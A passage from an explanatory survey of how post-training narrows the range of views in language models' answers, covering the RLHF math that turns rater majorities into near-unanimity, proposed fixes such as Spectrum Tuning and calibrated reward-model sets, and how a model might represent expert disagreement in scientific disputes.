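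Lake and colleagues concluded that the text missing from chat answers was mostly unhelpful. They based this on GPT-4's judgments of how helpful each of five base answers was and how fully one chat answer covered it. Their other measurements fit this conclusion. From base to chat answers, the share of words that two answers to the same question had in common rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the 434 controversial questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the 50 open-ended ones. GPT-4's average helpfulness rating rose from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 5 on the controversial questions and from 3.1 to 4.9 on the open-ended ones.

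They also found that much of the change does not require training. When prompted with a few example answers and a summary of what the chat model had said, the base model could write answers almost as close to the chat model's as the chat model's were to each other. This suggests that tuning mostly selects from what the base model can already produce.

The evidence is weakest for controversial questions, which matter most for pluralism. Lake and colleagues report the check for missing material only for the open-ended questions, which include requests for advice on managing time. For the controversial questions, they report which side each answer took, but not whether the chat model kept the arguments in the base model's answers. Helpfulness is also a poor test of whether a view is worth keeping. "Leave the streets alone, I need my car for work" is not a helpful answer, but it states a position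 that many residents hold.

A "both" label does not always indicate a good answer, either. One of the controversial questions asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. An answer that treats yes and no as equally sound presents more sides than a plain "no", but it creates a false balance.

Not every assistant makes up for lost variety with longer answers. On the controversial questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's and even more similar to one another (0.45). The study did not include a base version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison, but Llama 2 Chat's answers may have been unusually thorough.

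Karouzos and colleagues tested the quality explanation on tasks with checkable answers. They measured how much of the loss in variety remained when they counted only correct answers. It was less than 10% on one set of programming problems, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on instructions with strict formatting rules. Removing mistakes therefore explains nearly all of the loss on the programming problems but little of it on the formatting instructions. The same test can't be applied to a question about abortion, which has no answer key.

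In the climate answers that Peter and colleagues studied, nuclear energy and political change became rarer after post-training. Those answers are not useless, which is a reason to doubt that only unhelpful text disappears. But the prompts allowed only one sentence, so responses had no room to combine several views as Lake and colleagues describe.

Coverage scores in OvertonBench are low, about 0.4 at best. Grief-Albert and colleagues cite them as a sign that post-trained models underrepresent the spread of human viewpoints. But every model in OvertonBench was an assistant, and a base model that takes one side per answer might have scored even lower, so the scores do not refute Lake and colleagues. They do limit what the shift to Overton pluralism can mean, since an answer can present both sides of a yes-or-no question and still miss most of the viewpoints people hold.

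A direct test would score base and assistant answers with the same coverage measure, first one answer at a time and then several answers from the same model together. If Lake and colleagues are right, the assistant should score higher when people read one answer, and the base model should have little or no advantage when they read five.

### What before-and-after comparisons cannot show

Even a clear difference between two released versions does not identify its cause. Most developers keep their post-training data private, so if an assistant favors one answer, outsiders can't tell whether it learned this from the raters' preferences, the example answers or a safety rule. Post-training also changes the length, format and tone of answers as well as their content, and researchers usually have to prompt the two versions differently. Karouzos and colleagues avoid some of these problems because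 Olmo's data are public, but the Think and Instruct models differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot prove that the narrow choice of example writers caused the larger early loss.

A worse score after tuning may also mean that the model lost very little, because some base models' answers are nearly random. In SimBench, the base version of Llama 3.1 (70B) had an average total variation distance of 0.328 from people's answers, compared with 0.348 for a uniform distribution. The tuned version was closer to people, at 0.263, when it stated percentages. If tuning had instead moved such a model further from people, it would have replaced uninformative answers with overconfident ones rather than suppressed opinions that the model once represented.

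None of this evidence covers the most capable models, because their developers do not release the base versions. Claude Opus 4.6 stated percentages more accurately than any other model in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, with a distance of 0.142, but nobody outside Anthropic can test its base model on the same questions.

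## Why preference training narrows answers, and experiments that test it

Answers narrow partly for a mathematical reason. The standard objective of preference training can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers, even when the training works as designed. Comparisons of released models cannot show why answers narrow, but researchers have studied the narrowing in controlled experiments and proposed training methods to prevent it.

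### How 60% of raters becomes 98% of answers

Suppose raters compare two answers, A and B, and 60% prefer A. In RLHF, a reward model first turns such choices into scores. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer A depends on the gap between the rewards r(A) and r(B):

share preferring A = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

A share of 60% means that e^(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Training then looks for the answer distribution π that maximizes:

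average reward − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model's distribution, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The penalty discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. Without it, the best strategy would be to give the higher-scoring answer every time, even if only 51% of raters preferred it, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. With the penalty, the optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β):

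π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

Dividing A's probability by B's gives the odds of A:

odds of A = starting odds × 1.5^(1/β)

If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds in favor of A are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so A gets 98% of the probability. DPO has the same optimum. The table shows A's share for other majorities and penalties, again from an even start.

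| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the result for two answers and extends it to more. The paper reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If raters chose between any two plans for the car-free streets in proportion to each plan's support, a β of 0.1 would turn the residents' 50/30/20 split into 99.4%, 0.6% and 0.01%.

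In these formulas, β multiplies the penalty, so a small β means weak restraint. Some researchers divide the penalty by β instead, so their β of 10 is equivalent to 0.1 here.

### Why next-word prediction behaves differently

A base model learns from a different objective. Its loss on each passage is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose 60% of passages continue with A and 40% with B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67. Raising that probability to 0.98 lowers the loss on passages that continue with A, but raises it so much on the others that the average rises to 1.58. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, add the condition that training should go through the data no more than about once.

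The same loss can also narrow a model's answers if the examples are one-sided. When every question in a tuning set has one approved answer, the model matches the frequencies by giving that answer all the probability. The exponent in the RLHF formula therefore cannot fully explain narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues found that learning from examples reduced the variety of Olmo 3's output more than DPO did.

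### What the calculation assumes

The formula describes the end point of training, which real training may not reach. Developers can stop early, but Xiao and colleagues note that this reduces the distortion without removing it, because the target itself is skewed. Incomplete training may be one reason Durmus and colleagues saw no strong effect when they varied the amount of RLHF.

Under this formula, the dominant answer can also be a summary of both positions, because raters compare whole responses and many may prefer a summary to an argument for either side. If 60% do, the same arithmetic gives the summary 98% of the probability. The model's answers then become nearly identical, but each covers more views, as Lake and colleagues observed in Llama 2's chat version. Preference training thus inherently tends to reduce distributional pluralism, but its effect on Overton pluralism depends on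 what raters prefer.

Sharpening a majority can make a model more accurate when raters disagree because some of them made mistakes. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in a widely used preference dataset, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer and 40% make a mistake, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is more accurate than they are. But the training objective treats differences in values the same way it treats errors.

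### Changing the penalty

Raising β to 1 reproduces the raters' 60/40 split only if the starting model gives both answers equally often. If it gives A only 10% of the time, a β of 1 raises A to just 14%, and a β of 0.1 raises it to 87%. The β that would produce 60% differs from question to question.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse". If the starting model almost never gives a particular answer, training with a β of 1 leaves that answer rare even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. They therefore replace the penalty with an entropy bonus, so that the optimal model matches the reward model's preferences regardless of the starting model.

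The method failed when applied directly, because almost all possible strings of words are nonsense and the bonus rewarded the model for spreading its probability over them. Perplexity, which rises as text becomes less natural, went from about 7 under ordinary RLHF to more than 2,300 on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. A revised version applies the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model. It reduced the divergence between the trained model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 (7B) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

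These figures measure agreement with a reward model, which may misrepresent people, and they concern individual responses instead of opinions. Xiao and colleagues found that, given two random responses, the starting model usually assigned nearly all the probability to one. They suggest that differences in length may be the cause, since every added word lowers a response's probability. Unequal probabilities therefore don't necessarily show that the model favors one opinion, because both responses may make the same argument.

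Slocum and colleagues keep the starting model's influence but control it separately. The usual penalty combines two terms: one rewards entropy, and the other rewards responses that the starting model finds likely. They give the first term its own weight, α, and leave β on the second:

odds of A = (starting odds)^(β/α) × (raters' odds)^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. With α at 1, a model that starts out evenly split between the two answers gives A 60% of the time. In practice, values in between worked best, because quality declined when α was high. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.2, for example, an answer preferred by a 60% majority would still make up 88% of the model's responses.

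The researchers trained versions of Mistral-7B with this method and with DPO, and compared the variety and quality of their chat responses. Raising DPO's temperature also adds variety, but it acts on one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and soon produces gibberish. The new method gave a better tradeoff between variety and quality on all nine pairings of three variety measures with three quality measures. It also solved more of the hardest school math problems when the model had 128 attempts at each, though DPO did best on easy and medium ones. On multiple-choice knowledge tests, the new method's model had confidence that more closely matched its accuracy. One of the variety measures, in which GPT-4o-mini rated how much four responses disagreed, comes close to measuring a range of views. But none of these tests compares the model with a surveyed population, so the researchers proved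 proportional representation only for an ideal optimum and did not demonstrate it in a trained model.

### Training a model toward one side

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, asked whether narrowing affects only a model's default answers or also its ability to answer from another perspective when told to. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers. The questions cover six dimensions that Geert Hofstede used to compare cultures, such as individualism versus collectivism.

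For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, for a total of twelve runs per model. They tested the copies on questions they had kept out of training, including every question about work and family. A model passed the steering test on a question only if it gave the matching answer when told to follow each side in turn. It passed the recognition test only if it picked the answer that fit a description of each side. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1, which the researchers trained on example answers.

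| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The first figure is 50% by construction, because each question counts once for each side. After one-sided training, the model chose the trained side on essentially every question and had almost no ability to choose the other. The results were almost the same on the unseen topics of work and family, so the model had learned a general leaning rather than just memorizing answers.

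On most of the questions where steering failed, the models also failed to recognize which answer fit which side. The researchers then trained the collapsed models on this recognition task alone. Steerability returned to 95%, while the default mostly stayed where the first training had put it. A developer could therefore keep a chosen default without giving up the model's ability to represent other views.

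"Failure to recognize" may overstate what the model lost. Random guessing would score 25% on the recognition test, so a score of 11% suggests that the model often chose its trained answer whatever the prompt asked. The model could also still argue for the opposing side in its own words, even though it had nearly stopped selecting that side's option. Its free-text answers to requests for the opposing side fell only from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral and 7 fully follows the instruction. Dierking and colleagues also acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one may have directly improved the other.

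A second experiment, with 719 political questions from Pew surveys, fits the recognition explanation less well. The two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. One-sided training reduced steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so losing the ability to recognize the other side's answers cannot explain the decline. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%.

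### The effect of weaker penalties and divided raters

Dierking and colleagues also tested the prediction that a weaker penalty narrows answers more. They divide by β, so the values here are the reciprocals of theirs. When they trained Llama 3.1 with RLHF and a β of 0.2, it chose the trained side on 52% of questions. The share rose to 69% at 0.05 and 92% at 0.001.

To imitate disagreement among raters, they reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. At the weakest penalty, the model trained on a 75/25 split chose the majority side 93% of the time, about as often as with unanimous raters. With a 55/45 split, it did so 70% of the time. In the 75/25 case, the minority view began to disappear before the model was trained on the rewards, because most of the reward models had already learned to favor the majority side on nearly every question. In the two-answer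 derivation, by contrast, the reward model represents the disagreement accurately, and the later optimization magnifies the majority's lead. Real preference data could produce both effects.

The RLHF results are less certain than those from training on examples, because the trained models often gave less than half their probability to the two answer letters, and the scores compare only the probability on those letters. In free text, the default moved further toward the trained side as the penalty weakened, but the models with the weakest penalties were easier to steer than those with the strongest.

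The DPO experiments gave the clearest evidence that a narrow default and poor steerability are separate problems. GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side almost every time at every penalty (β) tested. With a β of 2, it could still be steered to either side on more than 80% of questions, but with a β of 0.05, it could be on fewer than 25%.

### What this says about deployed models

Dierking and colleagues say that their setup is not meant to describe deployed models, whose training combines many goals. Their training used one kind of question and permitted only one side. Companies train assistants to follow varied instructions, which may include writing from a requested viewpoint. The quick recovery after recognition training suggests that some practice of this kind could protect steerability.

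The experiment also provides evidence that ordinary post-training need not destroy steerability. Before the one-sided training, GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished commercial assistant, and it could be steered to either side on most of the CDEval questions. OpenAI's post-training had not caused the near-total loss of steerability that the one-sided training produced.

A less extreme loss is still plausible. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues compared base models from three families with their released assistants on tasks such as predicting a person's next answer from earlier ones. The assistants were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On general tests of knowledge and skill, examples in the prompt helped the assistants as much as they helped the base models. However, adapting to a stranger's answers is harder than arguing for a named position,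 so an assistant that adapts badly could still argue well.

The laboratory results suggest that if a company tunes a model on thousands of examples of its preferred stance, with no examples of answering from other stances, the model may lose some of its ability to answer from those stances, in addition to the intended change in its default. How often companies do this is unknown.

### Setting a target for each view

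Dierking and colleagues propose a method for cases where a developer wants high reward on some qualities and a range of views on others. The developer chooses a target distribution q over the possible views, and training adds a penalty when the model's distribution departs from it. If p is the distribution that ordinary RLHF would produce, the optimum gives view s a probability proportional to:

p(s)^(1 − w) × q(s)^w

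The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and grows as the new penalty gets stronger. With the 98/2 split from the first example and a target of 60/40, A's share is 90% when w is 0.5 and 68% when w is 0.9. The method changes only how often each view appears, so within a view the model still favors the responses with the highest reward. This also avoids the difficulty of treating every rewording as a separate preference.

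The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses a language model to place each response on a seven-point scale between two sides. The researchers tried it twice on free-text CDEval questions with a version of Llama 3 (8B). In one run, they rewarded answers that favored competition and achievement, and set a target split between accepting and questioning hierarchy. The share of answers on the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while the divergence from the hierarchy target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, with a target for individualism, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67.

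The target applies to all the relevant questions together, so a model could meet it by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Someone who asked repeatedly about the car-free streets might then get the same position every time. The researchers invented the targets for the test instead of taking them from a survey, and they did not check whether the method preserves steerability.

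### Training on many people's answers

Spectrum Tuning returns to the objective that rewards matching frequencies, but applies it to data chosen for variety. Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individuals' survey answers, ratings on which people disagree, and random draws from known distributions. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists several outputs from the same source, such as one person's answers to a series of questions. The model learns to predict only the outputs. For the first output, it has only the description, so it does best by giving each possible answer a probability that matches its frequency. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones from that source.

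The researchers trained three base models and tested them on data from other sources. The table shows the average JS divergence from people's answers on 1,000 GlobalOpinionQA questions.

| Model | Base | Released assistant | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets, which also covered personality, books and film reviews, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in 1. It also raised the share of probability on valid answers from about half in base models to over 90%.

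The large advantage over the released assistants comes partly from scoring answer probabilities, which works against assistants. The comparison with base models is fairer and shows modest gains. Accuracy in predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey from their earlier answers rose by 0.1 to 3.2 percentage points.

The resulting models are better suited to simulating respondents than to advising users. In a test with open-ended chat requests, people judged whether each of Gemma's responses was valid. On one set of 100 prompts, the model trained with Spectrum Tuning produced more distinct valid responses than the base model or the assistant. On another set, where many prompts had precise requirements such as a word limit, it did no better than the base model and often failed to follow instructions.

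### Several reward models instead of one

Another way to avoid magnifying a majority is to stop combining raters' preferences into a single score. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the models that score A above B equals the share of raters who prefer A. For example, if 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, three of five equally weighted models should score A higher and two should score B higher.

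The developer then trains a separate assistant with each reward model. Any one assistant may give the same answer nearly every time, but choosing among the five at random restores the 60/40 split. The developer could also show all five answers together or let users choose the assistant that suits them, so one set of models could serve all three kinds of pluralism.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of reward models proportional to 1/ε is enough to achieve an average squared error of ε, regardless of the number of raters. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they add reward models one at a time, training each on the errors that remain.

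In their experiments, these sets had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function. That baseline is weak for divided questions because a single function can only rank one response above the other. It therefore counts as predicting 100% or 0%, and on a 60/40 split its squared error is at least 0.16. Calibration error here also measures how reward models rank pairs of responses, and doesn't directly measure the text an assistant would write.

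Matching the raters' split on every pair still does not recover their actual viewpoints. If 60% prefer A to B on one question and 60% prefer C to D on another, the percentages don't show whether these are the same people or largely different ones. The method needs no information about who the raters are, which protects their privacy and avoids crude demographic groups, but a reward model in the set may combine opinions that no real person holds together.

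### Rewarding answers that contain several views

The methods above change how often a model gives each answer. Fu and colleagues keep the pressure toward high-reward responses but reward responses that each cover many views. Concentrating on the best response is then harmless, because Overton pluralism requires only one good response.

The training questions come from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations with perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. The model being trained lists its perspectives and then summarizes them for the user. A separate program matches each listed perspective with at most one in the reference set, so repeating a point earns no extra reward. The reward depends mainly on the share of the reference set that the response covers, with smaller bonuses for avoiding duplicates and following the required format.

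Another program scored responses to test questions from the same collection by estimating how strongly they implied each reference perspective. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 21.0 out of 100, or 27.3 when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After training, it averaged 47.2 without such a request. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when asked for several perspectives. The trained model also improved on OvertonBench's questions, which weren't used in training, but stayed slightly behind GPT-5.4. Some of its advantage on the first test therefore probably came from learning what ValuePrism's perspectives look like, though the improvement on OvertonBench shows that it also learned something more general.

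When the researchers removed the bonus for avoiding duplicates for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, its responses kept getting longer during training while coverage stayed about the same. With the bonus, response length leveled off, and the share of distinct perspectives rose from about 91% to 98%.

Like the OvertonBench score, the reward does not penalize distinct views from outside the reference set. A language model wrote the perspectives in that set and people checked them, but a view that the language model omitted would earn the trained model no reward, however many people hold it.

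## What a model should match in a scientific dispute

A survey of political opinion measures the public's views directly. If 50% of residents want a broad expansion of car-free streets, a model that reports 50% is right. But residents may also disagree about a fact, such as whether closing a street to cars reduces sales in its shops. The share of people who believe each answer does not establish what happens to sales. In a scientific dispute, opinions are at best evidence about which hypothesis is true, so using them as a benchmark's target requires a justification.

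A benchmark could compare a model with public opinion, experts' votes, experts' degrees of confidence, counts of published papers, or the weight of evidence (how probable the available evidence makes each hypothesis). These targets can give very different figures for the same dispute.

Public opinion is the easiest target to rule out when specialists have studied the question. Koehler (2016) writes in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* that about 97% of scientific reports support the claim that people are warming the climate, while a substantial part of the public does not believe that warming is happening. A model that matched the public would pass that disbelief on to many of its users. Its answers would be accurate only if users had asked what the public thinks.

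A benchmark that replaces the public with experts still has to choose which experts to use, because experts in one domain can disagree by specialty. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists domain experts as one candidate population, alongside global users, local communities and historically marginalized groups. In a *Nature* survey of physicists, reported in Gibney's *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (2025), the most popular view was the Copenhagen interpretation. Almost half of the experimental physicists favored it, compared with 33% of the theorists, according to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*. The figure was 20% among researchers who specialize in philosophy or the foundations of quantum theory, according to The Quantum Insider's *A Century Into Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree What It Means*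 (2025). Those specialists have probably thought hardest about the question, but some may have entered the field because they disliked the standard view.

### Votes and degrees of confidence

Suppose 100 economists study the street question, and each gives a 60% chance to hypothesis A, that sales fall, and a 40% chance to hypothesis B, that they do not. If they must choose one in a survey, all 100 choose A, although their mean confidence in A is 60%. If instead 60 economists are certain of A and 40 are certain of B, the vote is 60 to 40, and the mean confidence in A is still 60%.

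The vote doesn't record the doubt in the first group, and the mean is the same for both groups, so a benchmark needs each expert's confidence as well as the average. The Wasserstein distance can then compare whole distributions of confidence. Between these two groups it is 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) makes the same distinction in a simulation of scientists, measuring each agent's uncertainty between theories separately from disagreement among confident agents.

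Experts often choose a view without being confident that it is correct. Slashdot's *Physicists Disagree Wildly on What Quantum Mechanics Says About Reality* (2025) reports that only 24% of respondents to the *Nature* survey were confident that their chosen interpretation was correct. An "uncertain" option records some of this doubt, provided researchers keep those answers in the analysis. Koehler cites a panel of leading US economists in which 40% agreed that automation was a central reason for stagnant wages, 24% disagreed and 35% were uncertain. Dropping the uncertain answers, as OpinionQA's alignment score drops refusals, would raise agreement from 40% to 62.5%.

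Expert surveys are also small. If 12 of 20 randomly chosen specialists favor A, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 81%, so most of the field could in fact not favor A. As with small demographic groups, sampling error makes even a perfect model look wrong, here by about 9 points on average if the field's true share is 60%. Asking experts how confident they are in A can reduce this noise. Any 20 economists from the first group would give a mean of exactly 60%, but in the second group the mean would be as noisy as the vote.

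### Agreement among experts who share sources

The probability that a hypothesis is true can differ greatly from the share of experts who favor it, even when that share is known precisely. Suppose hypotheses A and B start out equally likely, and each expert independently picks the true one 60% of the time. Each vote for A then multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote for B divides them by 1.5. If 100 experts split 60–40 for A, it has 20 more votes than B, so the odds in its favor are 1.5 to the twentieth power, or about 3,300 to 1.

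Hardly anyone would treat a 60–40 split among 100 experts as near-proof, and one good reason not to is that experts are not independent. They read the same papers, use the same data and train in the same laboratories. At the extreme, all 100 might favor A because of a single study that has a 60% chance of being right. Their agreement would add nothing to the study, and A's probability would still be 60%. A unanimous vote can therefore be much weaker evidence than a divided one. More generally, N experts whose votes have a correlation of ρ carry about as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent experts. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 experts are equivalent to about nine independent ones.

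Research on stomach ulcers is a well-known example. On the usual account, most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a 1954 study found none in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. The study had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. A poll of specialists in the 1960s would have found strong agreement that excess acid caused ulcers, but much of that agreement would have rested on that one study. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that bacteria were the main cause, and they won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005.

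Hallgren and colleagues' simulation shows how agreement can spread without new evidence. Sixteen agents compare two theories of combustion. The phlogiston theory predicts that a burning solid loses mass, and the oxygen theory predicts that it gains mass. Eight agents observe the mass, which rises, and the other eight observe only how much gas the solid takes up. When the groups share what each theory predicts but not how strongly they favor it, the mass observers favor oxygen and the gas observers favor phlogiston. When they also share how strongly they favor each theory, both groups favor oxygen. A poll would then find sixteen supporters of the oxygen theory, though only eight have seen the evidence that separates the two theories.

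### Why effort differs from belief

Published papers are easier to count than expert opinions, but counting them mostly measures where researchers have put their effort. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) explains why some researchers should sometimes put their effort into a method they think is less promising. Kitcher imagines chemists with two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. They all use the first because they agree it is more promising, but only the second would have worked, so they never find the structure.

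In the simplest version of Kitcher's model, a method with n workers succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is its chance with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly additional workers help. If at most one method can succeed and N workers are available, the best split is the one where moving a worker from either method to the other would bring no gain:

p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N − n))

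Solving for n gives the number who should use the first method:

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k

Suppose the methods' chances are 0.6 and 0.4, N is 100 and k is 0.05. The best split is 54 to 46, which gives the community a 92% chance of success, compared with 60% if everyone uses the first method. Scientists who all know these chances would therefore vote 100 to 0 for the first method, divide their confidence 60 to 40, and ideally divide their effort 54 to 46. The best split depends on how much extra workers help. If k were only 0.004, all 100 should use the first method.

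Kitcher applies similar reasoning to theories. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher argues that geology was better off because they persisted, even if the evidence at the time favored their opponents.

Scientists may divide their effort usefully without meaning to. If everyone wants the prize for a discovery, a crowded method is less attractive because more people are competing for it. In the numerical example, researchers who cared only about the prize would split 63 to 37 and have a 91% chance of success. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, likewise argues that giving all the credit to the first discoverer helps allocate effort efficiently. These conclusions may be fragile. Michael Weisberg and Ryan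 Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions and found that the models behaved differently, according to the University of Pennsylvania's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*.

Later models represent scientists as a network whose members learn from each other's results. In some of these models, communities that share every result at once settle on the wrong approach more often, because an early misleading result reaches everyone. Slower communication or some stubbornness keeps scientists pursuing the alternative for longer, but too much of both can prevent the community from ever agreeing. These models give a reason to maintain diversity for a while, but not to pursue every theory forever.

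A benchmark that measured belief by counting papers would therefore count sensible exploration as doubt. In Kitcher's example, it would overstate the case for the less promising method. Elsewhere, funding or fashion might have the opposite effect. Raw counts also include work that specialists ignore. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that knowing what not to read is an important professional skill that scientists learn from contact with other experts. When the researchers told a custom version of ChatGPT to treat ten fringe physics papers as authoritative, it answered fluently, but physicists scored most of its answers two out of ten or lower.

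The standard for pursuing an idea is also lower than the standard for believing it. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) defends pursuing several lines of research as a way of spreading risk, but only for ideas above a threshold of promise. In 1930, a funding agency might reasonably have counted continental drift among the ideas worth pursuing, while a textbook writer might have given it one sentence. A model's answer therefore has to depend on whether the user is deciding which ideas to pursue or which to believe.

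### Applying the three kinds of pluralism

A distributionally pluralistic model would match the economists' confidence by answering "sales fall" 60% of the time and "sales do not fall" 40% of the time. Two users in five would get the less likely hypothesis with no warning. If the probability that sales fall is 60%, the sampled answers would be wrong 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), while a model that always answered "sales fall" would be wrong 40% of the time. Sampling is useful for simulating a panel of experts, but it makes a single answer less reliable.

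A model that always gives the likelier answer hides the uncertainty. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reports that models tend to default to "no" when asked to judge scientific debates with mixed results, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections. Users can't tell how strong the evidence is from a verdict alone, whether the model samples it or always gives the same one.

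Steerable pluralism suits research better. A scientist who favors A can ask for the best case for B, and Kitcher's argument gives a reason to think a community benefits when somebody develops that case. The user chose the perspective, so the answer is less likely to mislead, as long as the model does not invent evidence.

Under Overton pluralism, the model would list every live hypothesis. This informs users better than a sampled answer, but the definition of a reasonable answer would include a claim just because it is popular, and popularity should not be enough on a factual question. Even when every hypothesis belongs on the list, the list can create a false balance.

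### False balance and statements of support

*The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) explains why false balance in journalism can mislead even a sensible reader. If someone inherits an unsigned painting and hears two equally qualified art historians disagree about who painted it, they are right to suspend judgment. People without specialist knowledge often have to judge the state of the evidence by whether experts disagree. If a report presents one climate scientist and one climate change denier in the same way, this reasoning leads the audience to conclude that the evidence is evenly divided.

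Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models state how much support each view has. Koehler tested whether balanced comments still mislead people who have that information. In one experiment, 393 people saw what percentage of a panel of economists agreed with, disagreed with or were uncertain about a policy statement. Some also saw a short comment from an economist on each side. On statements with strong consensus, such as one on carbon taxes that 93% of the panel supported and 2% opposed, the comments made people perceive less agreement. They also made people less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide policy. On statements that divided the panel, the comments made little difference.

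Three similar experiments with film reviews found modest effects. The largest effect came when participants had to rate each excerpt, which made them pay attention to it. A chatbot's answer may have the same problem, since readers are likely to pay more attention to a paragraph arguing for each hypothesis than to a sentence giving the percentages.

Everyone in Koehler's experiments saw the percentages, so the experiments do not show that stating support is useless. Other studies tested the effect of adding such information to a report. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) describes three experiments by Megan Imundo and David Rapp in which statements from climate change deniers reduced people's faith in climate scientists, even when the scientists' own arguments appeared alongside them. Emphasizing the expert consensus reduced the weight people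 gave the deniers. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) also found that describing how experts divide over a claim can reduce the uncertainty that conflicting reports create.

The effect of false balance does not appear in every study. *Trump Lies, Truth Dies?* describes experiments from around the 2020 US election in which falsely balanced reports had largely no effect on beliefs about voter fraud, possibly because many participants had already made up their minds. None of these studies used answers from a language model, and Koehler measured how people perceived experts' opinions, not what they came to believe themselves.

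Together, the experiments support listing hypotheses with their degree of support when experts are divided, and leading with the consensus when they agree. The answer also has to make clear what kind of support it means. "All the economists favor A" and "the economists give A a 60% chance" are both true of the first group, but a shopkeeper might make different decisions depending on which one they read. The two kinds of support in OpenAI's Model Spec, acceptance and evidence, can also favor different hypotheses. Hallgren and colleagues conclude that an AI system that helps scientists should be able to hold several theories at once and communicate its support for each and what each predicts.

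### Scoring answers against outcomes

Nobody can look up the weight of evidence in a survey, but researchers can test a model's probabilities on disputes that are later resolved. A model is calibrated if the hypotheses to which it gives a 60% chance turn out to be true about 60% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Calibration alone is a weak standard, since a model could achieve it by giving every hypothesis the same average chance. The Brier score also rewards telling likely hypotheses from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome, which is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. If the hypothesis has a probability p of being true, the expected score is:

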